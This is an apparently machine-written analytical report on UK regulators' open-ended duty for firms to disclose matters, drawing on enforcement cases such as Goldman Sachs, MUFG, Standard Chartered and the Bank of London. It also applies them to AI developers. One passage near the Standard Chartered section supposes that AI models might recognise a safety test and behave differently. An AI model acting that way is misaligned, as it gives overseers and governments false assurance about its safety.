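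The complaint about the size of the fine had more substance. The FSA accepted that it had no comparable earlier decisions. The law firm Milbank observed in *FSA Fines Prudential and Publicly Censures Its CEO* (2013) that previous Principle 11 cases had mostly involved small brokers or advisers who had sent the FSA incorrect reports. Milbank also thought the FSA had given inadequate reasons for rejecting Prudential's argument that the regulator should have to prove its case to the criminal standard. The FSA had applied the civil standard, which required it to show only that a breach was more likely than not.

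No court or tribunal decided any of these points. Both companies referred their cases to the Upper Tribunal, which could have reconsidered them independently, but they settled and withdrew. In Prudential's *Statement re FSA enforcement action* (2013), the chairman said the group regretted "with hindsight" not telling the FSA earlier, but he did not say the FSA had been right about the law.

The final notices therefore record how the regulator interprets its own rule, and a tribunal could disagree. A firm planning a large acquisition would be unwise to rely on a tribunal doing so. The FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* still includes the wording about proposals that a group company "may be considering".

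## What if the people who know are not the people who report?

The firm can still be in breach. Principle 11 and Fundamental Rule 7 apply to the firm as a whole, so a firm cannot excuse its silence by showing that its compliance department knew nothing. At Prudential, the directors who knew about the bid for AIA also decided when to tell the FSA. But in the cases of Goldman Sachs and the Japanese banking group MUFG, one part of the business had the information and another was responsible for reporting it.

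### The investigation into Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs International (GSI) is Goldman Sachs's London subsidiary. In late 2006 and early 2007 its New York affiliate, Goldman, Sachs & Co., put together an investment called Abacus, whose value depended on a portfolio of US subprime mortgage securities. GSI helped sell it to institutional investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking the New York company about Abacus in August 2008. The SEC later alleged that the marketing documents failed to disclose that a hedge fund, Paulson & Co., had influenced the choice of securities and was betting against them.

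Fabrice Tourre had worked on Abacus in New York. He moved to GSI in October 2007, and in November 2008 the FSA approved him for a role dealing with customers.

SEC staff can send a person or company a Wells Notice, which warns them that the staff may recommend charges and gives them a chance to argue against it. The SEC's commissioners then decide whether to bring a case.

The FSA identified three events that GSI's compliance department should have heard about.

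| Date in 2009 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | The SEC asked to interview some of GSI's London staff, and took their testimony in March and May | Four senior people at GSI knew in early February that it wanted to question Tourre or a colleague |
| 28 July | SEC staff warned the New York company of proposed charges, and a Wells Notice followed | Senior managers in New York, and some at GSI from September |
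| 29 September | SEC staff sent Tourre his own Wells Notice | Several senior managers at GSI |

Nobody told compliance about any of them. On 16 April 2010 the SEC began proceedings against the New York company and Tourre. According to the FSA's announcement, in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Goldman Sachs International £17.5 Million* (2010), GSI's compliance department first learned of the investigation when those proceedings began. GSI told the FSA the same day. By then Tourre had been in his approved role for more than six months after receiving the notice.

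The staff handling the investigation in New York saw it as a US regulator examining a US product. They expected to persuade the SEC to drop it or to settle on terms that would not be material. The New York company eventually settled for $550 million. Senior managers in London knew lawyers in New York were dealing with the SEC, and understood that GSI's own lawyers were being kept informed. They assumed the lawyers would tell anyone who needed to know.

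Goldman's registrations staff, based in New York, London and Asia, kept a worldwide record of employees' regulatory approvals. The FSA thought that if anyone had told this team about Tourre's notice, it would probably have seen that he had a UK approval, and GSI's compliance department would have found out about the notice.

### What GSI did wrong

GSI breached Principle 11 only by failing to tell the FSA about Tourre's Wells Notice. The allegations were relevant to whether he was fit to hold his role, although the FSA took no view on whether they were true. The FSA did not find that GSI should also have reported the interviews or the Wells Notice sent to the New York company.

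Those earlier events were part of the case under two other Principles. Principle 2 requires a firm to conduct its business with skill, care and diligence, and Principle 3 requires it to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs. GSI breached both because it had not considered what the investigation meant for its own obligations and had no adequate way to get the information to compliance.

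The FSA thought compliance needed to hear about all three events so that it could decide whether to report them. Staff therefore have to tell compliance about more than the firm has to tell its regulator. Staff who pass on only what they are sure is reportable are making that decision themselves, usually with less knowledge of the rules.

The FSA accepted that it was "not unreasonable" for GSI's managers to assume that the legal department would handle the matter properly, but it also thought the implications of Tourre's notice "should have been obvious" to them. These findings are hard to reconcile as judgments about individual managers. They make more sense as judgments about the firm, which was at fault because it let each manager rely on somebody else and had no way to check that anybody was doing the job.

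The FSA fined GSI £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million because the firm settled early. The fine covered all three breaches, and the FSA did not say how much was for the failure to report. It accepted that GSI had not deliberately withheld anything, had cooperated with the investigation and had made no profit from the breaches. No customer had suffered harm or been at risk of loss. The FSA still considered the breach serious because of the seniority of the managers who knew and the firm's resources, as GSI had made $4.8 billion before tax in 13 months. It also said that a complicated group structure would not excuse or mitigate such a failure.

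The case is only weak evidence that an open-ended duty reveals unforeseen matters. The FSA's guidance on whether people were fit for their roles already mentioned investigations by other regulators and warnings of possible proceedings, including those overseas. A compliance officer who saw Tourre's notice would easily have recognised that it mattered.

### Would a listed trigger have worked better?

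Goldman also failed to report the same Wells Notice on time in the United States, where a listed trigger applied. US firms have 30 days after learning of an employee's Wells Notice to report it on a standard form. Goldman's New York company did not update Tourre's record until 3 May 2010, more than seven months after it learned of his notice, according to *Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices* from FINRA, the US securities industry's own regulator. The company also failed to report a second employee's notice. The employees' outside lawyers had promptly told people at Goldman about both notices, but those people did not tell the compliance unit that filed the forms.

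The American rule required almost no judgement, so vagueness cannot explain this failure. The same breakdown in communication caused the UK breach, and a more precise UK rule would probably not have prevented it.

The problem is easier to fix when the duty lists specific triggers, though. FINRA criticised Goldman because its written procedures never mentioned Wells Notices, and a firm can correct that by mentioning them in its manual and naming the team to contact. A manual cannot list everything that an open-ended duty covers, so the firm has to give staff a sense of what might interest the regulator and someone to ask when they are unsure. An AI developer would need something similar, because the researchers who first notice an unexpected result are unlikely to be the people who deal with the government.

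### The MUFG case

In February 2017 the PRA fined two firms in the MUFG group for not telling it about an enforcement action in New York before the action became public. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (BTMU), a Tokyo bank with a London branch, paid £17.85 million. MUFG Securities EMEA, a London securities firm, paid £8.925 million.

In 2013 BTMU paid the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) $250 million to settle a case over payments that breached US sanctions. The settlement relied on a review of past transactions by the accountancy firm PwC. The DFS later concluded that BTMU had improperly pressured PwC to alter its report, and on 18 August 2014 it published a settlement with PwC that described what BTMU had done. According to the PRA, BTMU then believed there was a serious risk of further action, possibly including action against individuals.

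The DFS contacted BTMU's lawyers on 2 September. Three weeks later it told them that any settlement would include a large penalty and that it expected BTMU to take steps towards disciplining staff. It sent a list of people it wanted to know more about. The most senior was a former BTMU executive who now chaired MUFG Securities EMEA.

BTMU kept its Japanese regulators and some of its US regulators informed. New York law barred it from sharing confidential information about the negotiations without the DFS's consent. BTMU asked for and got consent to tell those regulators, but it never asked for consent to tell the PRA. The restriction also doesn't explain BTMU's silence in the second half of August, because it applied only once the negotiations had begun.

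Under BTMU's "hub and spoke" model for sharing information, local offices reported problems to Tokyo, which was supposed to tell any other offices affected. But a senior person at the London branch told the PRA that London compliance staff often learned of investigations abroad from the media. On 30 October, the London compliance staff alerted the PRA to a *New York Times* article reporting that the DFS was negotiating a new settlement with BTMU. Tokyo had known about the negotiations for almost two months but had not told the London staff.

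Staff in Tokyo finally told the London compliance staff on 6 November. The compliance staff advised that MUFG Securities EMEA should notify the PRA, and obtained legal advice that the group should ask the DFS for permission to do so. BTMU received separate advice to wait until the settlement was closer to completion, and did so.

MUFG Securities EMEA had its own opportunities to tell the PRA. One of its directors knew by early October that the matter might affect the chair. On 21 October the firm met the PRA specifically to discuss plans for the chair's succession, but did not mention the matter. On 5 November the director told BTMU's compliance staff in Tokyo that his firm would need to report the matter once the outcome was known, and they asked him to take no action. The firm's own compliance staff did not hear about it until 13 November.

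The DFS announced a $315 million settlement at about 4:12pm London time on 18 November and barred the chair from business involving the New York banks it regulated. The two firms told the PRA at 5pm.

The PRA found that both firms had breached Fundamental Rule 7 and that BTMU had also breached Fundamental Rule 6, which requires a firm to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively. BTMU's poor communication had left MUFG Securities EMEA with limited information. The PRA did not accept this as an excuse, because senior people at MUFG Securities EMEA knew enough to see that the chair's position might be at risk. The PRA (2018) later fined the chair and another director personally.

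### How the two failures differ

At Goldman, several senior people in London knew about Tourre's notice, but none of them seems to have thought about the FSA. MUFG restricted the information tightly, but it still reached London compliance staff 12 days before the announcement. They gave sound advice, but the people in Tokyo who controlled the negotiations did not act on it.

A reliable way of passing information to compliance would probably have been enough at Goldman. At MUFG, the advice would have come several weeks earlier, but managers in Tokyo could still have ignored it. The PRA found that BTMU had prioritised the New York settlement over telling the PRA, and better communication would not by itself have changed that. Compliance staff also need the authority to insist on a report, or at least to make senior management explain a refusal.

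The PRA accepted that BTMU's breaches were not deliberate, but it did not list lack of intent among the mitigating factors for MUFG Securities EMEA. It criticised that firm partly because a director, on learning that a colleague had consulted an outside adviser, worried that this might "cause trouble with the PRA".

When announcing the fines, the PRA (2017) said it expects a firm working in several countries to consider its responsibilities as a whole if a problem in one country may affect another. This is demanding for a subsidiary, which may have little power over its parent. GSI depended on colleagues in New York to tell it about SEC investigations, but the FSA still held GSI responsible for making sure they did. The PRA's later case against the bank Standard Chartered also involved slow escalation.

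### When does a firm know something?

Neither Principle 11 nor Fundamental Rule 7 mentions internal reporting, but both make it necessary. They place the duty on the firm, which can report only what reaches the people who speak for it. Suppose the engineers at the invented bank record the fault in its backup system on a list of repairs that compliance never reads. It is then unclear whether the bank "knows" about the fault.

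In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, considered a similar question about a listed trigger in New Zealand. An investment company's chief investment officer had bought a large shareholding without the board's knowledge, and the company failed to give the notice the law required. The court held that the officer's knowledge counted as the company's, because otherwise a company would have had a reason to keep its board ignorant.

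Whose knowledge counts as the firm's depends on the purpose of the particular rule, so *Meridian* does not settle how Principle 11 applies to a junior engineer. A 2026 Upper Tribunal ruling leaves similar doubt about Principle 1, which requires integrity. The tribunal held the private bank Banque Havilland responsible for what senior employees had done in the course of its business, but thought it would be unfair to hold the bank culpable for the conduct of a very junior one. Lawyers writing on Mondaq objected that firms now have to guess how senior an employee must be for the firm to be held responsible.

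Doubt about whether the engineers' knowledge counts as the bank's matters less for disclosure, because the FCA can also use Principle 3. If their knowledge does count, the bank's silence may breach Principle 11. If it does not, the bank may still have breached Principle 3 by giving its engineers no way to alert compliance. However, Principle 3 requires only reasonable care, so a bank with a good reporting system that one engineer ignored might not have breached it.

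The FCA has since made the need for an internal route explicit. Its *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* does not require ordinary employees to contact the regulator themselves unless reporting to it is part of their job. But since 24 April 2026 the guidance has told senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that staff and contractors in their area report any notifiable matter they learn of, so that the FCA hears of it promptly. The FCA had proposed that staff report "without delay" but dropped those words after some respondents asked for the same standard as in its other rules for senior managers, according to its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026).

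The guidance also covers a senior manager who learns of something outside their own responsibilities. They may normally assume that the colleague responsible is dealing with it, but the FCA expects them to ask if they are unsure. That might not have helped at GSI, where the managers seem not to have doubted that the lawyers were handling the matter.

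## How soon must a firm report a problem it is still investigating?

A firm must report a serious problem once it has good reason to suspect one, even if it does not yet know the cause or the exact size. The PRA took this position in December 2021, when it fined Standard Chartered Bank £46.55 million. Staff at the bank who knew about the problem met the PRA's supervisors every fortnight and did not mention it. At Goldman Sachs and MUFG, by contrast, news was slow to reach the people who dealt with the UK regulators.

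### How long would the dollars last?

In late 2017 the PRA was worried that dollars might drain out of Standard Chartered, a global bank with its headquarters in London. It set the bank a temporary target for the number of days it could keep paying out dollars without its normal sources of them, according to the PRA's final notice of 17 December 2021. The calculation assumes that the bank can no longer exchange other currencies for dollars or borrow in most wholesale markets, where banks raise money from other institutions, so it has to rely on cash and easily sold assets that it already holds in dollars.

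The PRA expected the bank to be able to last 91 days. The bank met this target by the 30 November 2017 deadline and began sending the PRA the underlying figures daily instead of weekly.

Errors in these figures matter because they can mislead the regulator. Suppose a bank holds $40 billion of suitable assets and would pay out a net $500 million a day, so it could last 80 days. If it mistakenly counts another $10 billion of assets, it will report 100 days, and the regulator will think the bank is safely above the target.

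### The five errors

Between March 2018 and May 2019, Standard Chartered found five errors in its figures.

| What was wrong | Size | Reported position was | Found | When the bank told the PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank left out some currency swaps | $1.8 billion | Too weak | 7 March 2018 | Not at the time |
| Some short-term borrowing had the wrong repayment dates | $10 billion | Too strong | 15 May 2018 | 29 May 2018, 14 days later |
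| The bank counted securities that it had already pledged | $3.3 billion | Too strong | By 23 July 2018 | 30 July 2018, 7 days after finishing its review |
| The bank counted clients' collateral but not its duty to return it | $7.9 billion | Too strong | 28 November 2018 | 1 April 2019, 124 days later |
| The bank overvalued some US asset-backed securities | About $2.5 billion | Too strong | 28 May 2019 | 3 June 2019, 6 days later |

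Treasury staff found the collateral error after comparing the PRA's measure with a new internal one. The PRA's measure was supposed to be more cautious, but it showed a larger surplus. They first assumed the internal measure was wrong. The next day they found a positive figure of about $10 billion in a spreadsheet line for money the bank owed, where the figure should have been zero or negative.

They told the regulatory reporting team the same day. By early December both teams had concluded that the error, if confirmed, made the bank look stronger than it was. The finance department began a review but also used it to look for unrelated errors and to update how the bank classified customer deposits. On 14 February 2019 the reporting team confirmed the error and put its effect at $8 billion. The bank still waited until the whole review finished on 29 March, and told the PRA on 1 April.

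Treasury staff had been meeting the PRA every fortnight since 7 December to discuss liquidity and market conditions. They usually gave the bank's latest survival period and its lowest expected surplus. Those who knew about the error did not think to mention it. The PRA accepted that this was unintentional, but found that they had created a misleading impression by giving the figures without saying that the bank was investigating them.

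### How far below the target was the bank?

The PRA asked the bank to recalculate its past figures. After correcting the collateral and valuation errors, the bank found that on about 40 of 413 days it could have lasted fewer than 91 days. On four occasions, it could have lasted fewer than ten days.

Many of the days on which the bank was below the target came when it had not yet told the PRA what it knew. A recalculation made before the bank found the valuation error showed it below the target on 17 days in the first three months of 2019. The survival period fell to 13 days on 27 February, almost two weeks after the reporting team had confirmed the collateral error and more than a month before the PRA heard about it. If the bank had told the PRA in December, the PRA could have asked it to hold more dollars that winter.

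The bank met its main liquidity requirement throughout, with an average of $41.1 billion to spare, and the feared loss of dollar funding did not happen. But the PRA objected that it had been relying on a wrong number to manage a risk that worried it, and that people at the bank had known the number might be wrong.

### Why did only one error breach Fundamental Rule 7?

The PRA gave these reasons for treating the bank's silence about the collateral error as particularly serious. The first estimate of the error was $10 billion, large enough to suggest that the bank might be below its target. The bank had already found three other errors in the same returns that year. It had also repeatedly failed to mention the problem at meetings, and had said nothing even after confirming it.

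The error in repayment dates is a useful comparison because it was also worth $10 billion. The bank spent ten days reviewing it and told the PRA four days later. The bank needed the review to be sure that the error had not taken it below 91 days. The PRA did not say that two weeks was acceptable, but it did not find a breach of Rule 7. A firm probably has time for a quick check before it reports, but not for an investigation lasting months.

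The bank did not report the missing swaps at the time because correcting them improved its position. The PRA did not treat that as a breach of Rule 7.

Like MUFG's Tokyo bank, this bank broke Fundamental Rule 6, which covers organisation and control. Its breach was in its weak controls over the figures. It had classed these returns as "non-priority" and did not test its controls over them. Two people had left the reporting team of about six in mid-2018, and the bank could not find qualified replacements. Staff knew they had to report confirmed errors to the PRA, but the bank had no written policy on when to report errors, including suspected ones. The reporting team also did not log the collateral error in a way that would have alerted senior managers, who learned of it only after the PRA did.

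The PRA thought that senior managers would probably have told it sooner. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found this convincing because the bank's senior management included a former chief executive of the FCA (*PRA fines Standard Chartered Bank £46 million for liquidity reporting failures*, 2021).

A bank can misreport its figures without breaching Rule 7. Two days after announcing the Standard Chartered fine, the PRA announced a fine of just over £5 million against Metro Bank, which had understated how risky some of its loans were. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA focuses on regulatory reporting with 2 Final Notices in 3 days* (2021), Metro Bank breached Fundamental Rules 2 and 6, which concern care and control.

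Standard Chartered's fine covered both of its breaches, and the PRA did not divide it between them. The PRA started at £70 million and took off 5% after considering, among other things, that the bank had found and fixed the errors itself and had cooperated fully. A 30% discount for settling early reduced the remaining £66.5 million to £46.55 million. The PRA (2021) said this was its largest fine to date in a case it had brought alone. Because the bank settled, no tribunal considered whether the PRA had interpreted Rule 7 correctly.

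### Reporting a suspicion before its cause is known

In the PRA's view, a firm may want to investigate further but cannot withhold important information for long periods while it does so. The PRA also expects a firm to tell it when the firm is investigating a material error. How the error had happened was "ancillary to knowing that the error had potentially occurred". Standard Chartered could have complied with Rule 7 by reporting the possible error early and confirming its size later.

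The bank could also have learned this from the PRA's rule on correcting inaccurate information, which had been in force since June 2014. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Inaccurate, False or Misleading Information*, a firm must notify the PRA if it reasonably suspects an error, and can provide the correct figures later if they are not yet available. In its final notice, the PRA did not find a breach of this rule or explain why it relied on Rule 7 instead.

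A listed trigger already covered the problem, so the case does not clearly show what an open-ended duty adds. The specific rule, as worded, was even stricter, because it makes no exception for errors that made the bank look weaker than it was. It therefore seems to have required notice of the missing swaps as well.

### The case for finishing the investigation first

First suspicions are often wrong. Standard Chartered's treasury staff at first doubted the wrong measure, and an immediate report would have passed that mistake on to the PRA. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that a firm that reports before investigating properly risks giving inaccurate information, while one that waits risks a fine for not being open. Mills & Reeve's *Self-reporting obligations for regulated financial services firms* describes a related worry, that an early report will "set hares running" over something that turns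 out not to matter. Reporting also takes time from the people trying to solve the problem, which matters when a team is as short-staffed as Standard Chartered's was.

These are good reasons to take a day or two over a first report and to word it carefully, but not to wait four months. By early December the bank could accurately have told the PRA, in a few sentences at the next meeting, that it had found an unexplained $10 billion in its figures and that its dollar position might be weaker than reported. The rest of the investigation established the cause and reduced the estimate to $7.9 billion, but the PRA should not have been relying on the figures in any case. Mills & Reeve advises firms to report when in doubt, keep to the known facts, avoid speculation and send updates later.

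Letting a firm investigate before it reports also means relying on it to investigate well. In 2019 the FCA fined Bank of Scotland £45.5 million for breaching Principle 11, having found that the bank investigated a suspected fraud poorly. According to the FCA's final notice, by May 2007 the bank suspected fraud at its Reading office, where a director had been lending far beyond his authority to struggling businesses. The FSA asked the bank to keep it informed of any fraud that might have occurred. The bank told the FSA three times that year that it had found no evidence of fraud, although some internal reports called the matter the "Reading fraud".

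The bank closed its investigation in August 2007, against the advice of its investigators, who wanted to do more work. It gave the FSA a brief summary that October but did not hand over the full report until July 2009, when it agreed that the report was "woefully inadequate". A court later convicted six people, including the director. The FCA accepted that the bank could not have had all the evidence used to convict them, but the bank had enough to report a suspicion. As at Standard Chartered, a specific rule applied alongside the open-ended duty, and it already required firms to report suspected frauds against them.

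A firm that tells the regulator early can usually keep investigating. In the FCA Handbook's *ENFG 3.6 FCA approach to firms conducting their own investigations* (2025), the FCA encourages firms to investigate problems themselves and invites them to discuss the scope of the work with it. Occasionally the FCA would prefer that a firm not investigate, because its questions might alert suspects in a criminal case, and a firm that waits until it has finished would learn this too late. Firms may withhold legally privileged reports, but they must still report the facts that Principle 11 covers.

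### Reporting in stages

The PRA has since made staged reporting part of a new rule on operational incidents, such as cyber attacks and system failures. The rule takes effect on 18 March 2027. Under *SS1/26* (2026), a firm should normally send a first report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is serious enough to report. It must update the report if the situation changes significantly, and complete it within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 if that is impracticable.

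Eight respondents to the consultation asked for assurance that they would not have to divert people from dealing with an incident. The PRA replied in *PS7/26* (2026) that firms should put recovery first, that the first report would ask only for essential information, and that this information might be imprecise.

The 24 hours start when the firm decides that the incident meets the threshold, so a firm that is slow to decide can still be slow to report. Firms do not have to report near misses under this rule. The invented bank with the faulty backup system would not have to report the fault as an operational incident, because it has not yet disrupted any service. But the PRA states that Fundamental Rule 7 and its general notification rules continue to apply, and the bank would have to report the fault under those.

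### When the return itself is wrong

Standard Chartered was already giving the PRA detailed figures every working day. Moving from weekly to daily returns did not help the PRA discover the collateral error, because the bank repeated the error more often. The bank's treasury staff used the same returns to check whether they were meeting the target, so they were misled too. They noticed the problem only because they had a second measure to compare with the first.

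HSBC Bank also wrongly but formally confirmed to the PRA that its systems met certain rules on protecting depositors, when it had marked 99% of one category of eligible deposits as ineligible for the UK's compensation scheme. The PRA found that the bank had breached Rule 7 by failing for about 15 months to alert it to problems with the marking of accounts.

An open-ended duty can provide a check on returns like these, because a firm must disclose its doubts about a number as well as the number itself. The check works only if the firm reports those doubts, which neither bank did in time. A narrower rule on correcting inaccurate information can have much of the same effect, as the PRA's rulebook shows.

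The open-ended duty matters more when the numbers are accurate but the regulator is now wrong about what they show. For example, an AI developer might correctly report its models' scores on a safety test while its researchers begin to suspect that the models could recognise the test and were behaving differently because of it. The developer would have no false figure to correct, but a government relying on the scores would reasonably expect to hear about the suspicion.

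## What does the enforcement record show?

UK regulators have fined firms for failing to disclose information without intending to deceive, as well as for deceit. These fines usually also covered some other failing. The record does not show how many firms comply, because regulators issue a final notice only after they discover a failure.

### The fines

The table lists 17 fines since 2010 where a regulator found a breach of Principle 11 or Fundamental Rule 7. Most of the FCA entries come from the FCA's *2015 fines*, *2018 fines*, *2019 fines*, *2020 fines* and *2022 fines*. The table is incomplete and leaves out FCA fines from 2016, 2017 and 2023, as well as the FSA's earlier cases against small firms.

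| Year | Firm | What else the regulator found | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Goldman Sachs International | Lack of care, weak controls | £17.5m |
| 2013 | The Prudential Assurance Company | Nothing else | £16m |
| 2013 | JPMorgan Chase Bank | Lack of care, weak controls, poor market conduct | £137.6m |
| 2014 | FXCM UK | Unfair profits from customers | £4m |
| 2015 | Bank of Beirut (UK) | Nothing else | £2.1m |
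| 2015 | Deutsche Bank | Weak controls, poor market conduct | £226.8m |
| 2015 | Threadneedle | Weak controls | £6m |
| 2017 | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ (BTMU) | Weak controls | £17.85m |
| 2017 | MUFG Securities EMEA | Nothing else | £8.9m |
| 2018 | Santander UK | Weak controls, unfair treatment of customers | £32.8m |
| 2019 | Bank of Scotland | Breach of more specific reporting rules | £45.5m |
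| 2019 | Tullett Prebon (Europe) | Lack of care, weak controls | £15.4m |
| 2020 | Charles Schwab UK | Poor protection of client assets, business outside its permission | £9m |
| 2021 | Standard Chartered | Weak controls | £46.55m |
| 2022 | Julius Baer International | Lack of integrity, weak controls | £18m |
| 2024 | HSBC Bank | Failures in deposit protection | £57.4m, shared with HSBC UK |
| 2026 | The Bank of London | Lack of integrity, imprudence, inadequate resources and other breaches | £2m, shared with its parent |

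The table also leaves out public censures. In August 2015 the FCA and PRA censured the Co-operative Bank instead of fining it. The bank's failings included not promptly telling them about planned changes to senior positions.

Principle 11 accounts for a small part of the FCA's enforcement work. Freshfields' *UK financial services enforcement round up and looking ahead to 2025* counts 65 FCA fines on firms in 2018 to 2022 and 2024. The table includes only five FCA fines from those years.

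### The Bank of London

The Bank of London case, which ended in March 2026, is the clearest example of deliberate concealment. The PRA authorised the bank in October 2021 but restricted its business while it hired staff and built its systems. To have the restrictions lifted, the bank had to show that it held £38 million of capital, enough to cover its minimum requirement, a safety margin and its expected first-year losses. Shareholders had to have already paid in this capital, so a promise to invest did not count.

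On 20 January 2023 a senior executive emailed the PRA that the bank had received new money from its parent company, and attached what the email called a bank statement. According to the PRA's final notice, the attachment was a statement of an account at the bank's law firm. The account contained £20.5 million, but the lawyers were holding it for four investors and could not release it until a larger fundraising was complete.

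Other documents were forged. One showed a £10 million payment that an investor had not made, and another showed a £1 million transfer that never took place. The bank also sent the PRA forged emails in which it appeared to instruct its lawyers to release the money. The PRA accepted all this in good faith and lifted the restrictions on 3 February. The £20.5 million reached the bank on 28 February and became capital the next day, when the bank issued the shares.

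Senior executives knew in February that the money had not arrived. They told each other that the bank did not need the capital until it began operating, because it was in "self-imposed mobilisation" (mobilisation is the PRA's name for the restricted period). The PRA considered this a deliberate attempt to justify not being open.

In September 2023 the PRA asked for a full history of the bank's capital, with verified data. The history it received that November repeated the false dates. The correct dates were already available at Companies House, the public register of UK companies.

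By then the bank was running out of cash, largely because of a loan to its parent, which stood at £16.6 million at the end of 2023. On 17 January 2024 the bank had £1.04 million of its own money available, enough for seven days but not for that month's salaries. Staff raised this to £4.28 million by freeing some money set aside as collateral, but the bank thought it needed £4.45 million to close down without loss to anyone.

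An internal presentation discussed whether to set up a crisis team and notify the regulators. Instead, executives began daily meetings under the name Project Rainbow, and everyone involved had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. One email described the project as "NOT about solvency assessment", although the parent's debts already exceeded its assets. In February someone removed all the finance papers from the agenda for the bank's board meeting.

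The PRA discovered the false capital figures by asking questions. In March 2024 it noticed that one return showed £6 million arriving by the end of that month, while another document counted the same money as capital in February. It learned of Project Rainbow only when its investigators read the bank's emails. The open-ended duty did not bring either matter to the PRA's attention, but it allowed the PRA to punish the bank for not disclosing them. The final notice lists ten failings under Fundamental Rule 7.

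The PRA (2026) said this was the first time it had fined a firm for failing to act with integrity. It calculated the fine in these steps:

- Under the penalty policy that applied for most of the period, it started with 30% of the bank's annual revenue of £3.7 million, which came to only £1.1 million.
- Under a newer policy, based on a firm's size and the seriousness of its conduct, the starting figure was £20 million. The PRA weighted the two figures by time and arrived at £3.4 million.
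- It added 20%, after considering matters such as the bank's poor cooperation and later improvements, which made £4.1 million.
- It raised this to £12 million because it thought a smaller fine would not deter the bank or other firms.
- It reduced the fine to £2 million because the bank and its parent showed that paying more would cause them serious financial hardship.

By the time of the fine, the bank had new investors and had replaced most of its senior management. Much of the cost therefore fell on people who had not deceived the PRA.

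### How did the regulators find out?

The table compares in more detail six of the cases, one of which involved two firms. The last column shows the time from when the regulator learned of the matter to the fine.

| Case | What the firm kept back | How the regulator learned of it | Intent | Time to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | A US warning of charges against an employee | The firm reported it when the US case became public | Not deliberate | 5 months |
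| Prudential | Its bid for AIA | The firm reported it after a leak | Not deliberate or reckless | 3 years 1 month |
| BTMU and MUFG Securities | Settlement talks in New York | London staff passed on a newspaper report | Not deliberate at BTMU | 2 years 3 months |
| Bank of Scotland | Its full findings on a suspected fraud | The bank eventually handed over its report | No finding of deceit | Almost 10 years |
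| Standard Chartered | A possible $10 billion error | The bank reported it four months late | Not deliberate | 2 years 8 months |
| The Bank of London | Missing capital and a cash crisis | Supervisors asked questions, then investigators read emails | Partly deliberate | About 2 years |

In the first three cases, the firms' silence ended when the matter became public, but this did not happen in the others. The first three concerned a takeover or a foreign investigation, which often ends in a public announcement whatever the firm tells its regulator, whereas an accounting error can remain unknown outside a firm indefinitely. An unexpected research result at an AI company is more like the accounting error, so a government could not count on learning of it unless the company disclosed it.

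The fines came too late to help with the original problem. Bank of Scotland's took longest partly because a criminal case came first.

### Does the duty matter only when something else is wrong?

In 13 of the 17 fines, the regulator also found a failing that was not about reporting. The exceptions are the Prudential Assurance Company, Bank of Beirut, MUFG Securities and Bank of Scotland. Their fines ranged from £2.1 million to £45.5 million, so a regulator can impose a substantial fine for reporting failures alone.

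Weak controls appear in at least nine of the cases. This may partly reflect the regulators' general focus on controls, since CMS Law-Now's *Enforcement in 2014* (2015) reported that the FCA took more action under Principle 3, its rule on controls, than under any other Principle.

The overlap also reflects how cases begin. Investigators looking into a trading loss may find that the firm was not fully open about it. JPMorgan's fine followed the "London Whale" trades, which lost $6.2 billion, and UNSW CLMR's *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. fined £137,610,000 for serious failings* (2013) treats the lack of openness as compounding the original problems. Deutsche Bank's case was mainly about misconduct over benchmark interest rates, but the FCA explained in *Deutsche Bank fined £227 million by Financial Conduct Authority* that the fine was so large because the bank had also misled it. Neither fine is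 a good guide to what a firm would pay for failing to inform the regulator alone.

Threadneedle, a fund management firm, told the FSA that people it had employed had taken over all dealing on certain desks, when they had not. Soon afterwards, according to Mondaq's *Threadneedle Asset Management Limited fined by UK regulator*, a manager on one desk made an unauthorised $150 million trade at four times the market value. The firm's outside back office caught it before clients could lose $110 million. Without that trade, the FSA might never have learned that the assurance was false.

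Regulators do not always use the open-ended duty when a firm fails to tell them about a problem. According to the law firm CMS, the broker Infinox discovered that it had failed to submit 46,053 transaction reports but did not tell the FCA, which found the gap in its own data. The FCA fined Infinox £99,200 in January 2025, but the FCA's list of fines cites only the rule on transaction reports. A count of Principle 11 cases therefore misses some cases in which the FCA knew that a firm had not disclosed a problem.

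### Do honest firms pay as much as dishonest ones?

The regulators fined Goldman Sachs, Prudential, BTMU and Standard Chartered even though they accepted that the firms had not meant to break the rules. They also punish carelessness about facts. Charles Schwab UK told the FCA, without checking properly, that its auditors had confirmed its systems for protecting client assets were adequate. The FCA (2020) found that this was untrue.

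Relative to the firm's size, the PRA treated deceit much more severely than honest failure. The Bank of London's £12 million penalty for a dishonest failure was more than three times its annual revenue, and even the reduced fine it paid was more than half its annual revenue. By comparison, the Prudential Assurance Company's fine was about 1.5% of a year's net profit. Standard Chartered paid more than 20 times as much as the Bank of London for an honest failure, but it is a far larger bank.

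### Why is there so little case law?

Firms have a strong incentive to settle. JPMorgan's fine would have been £196 million without its discount for settling early, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA fines JPMorgan Chase Bank £137m for "London Whale" failings* (2013). Charles Schwab UK saved £3.8 million by settling early. The Bank of London also settled but, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, received no further discount after its fine was reduced for hardship. None of the fines in the table appears to have led to a tribunal ruling on how much a firm must disclose under the open-ended duty.

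The Julius Baer case shows why readers should be cautious about findings that no tribunal has tested. The firm admitted acting without integrity and settled, while three individuals contested the FCA's case against them (Mishcon de Reya, *The issues that arise where one Final Notice is settled before others*, 2023). The Upper Tribunal later rejected the FCA's case that the individuals had lacked integrity, but the firm's fine stood.

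The closest ruling is the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), which concerned a bank chief executive's own duties. It offers some guidance on similar wording, but the tribunal did not decide what a firm owed under Principle 11.

### What is missing from the record?

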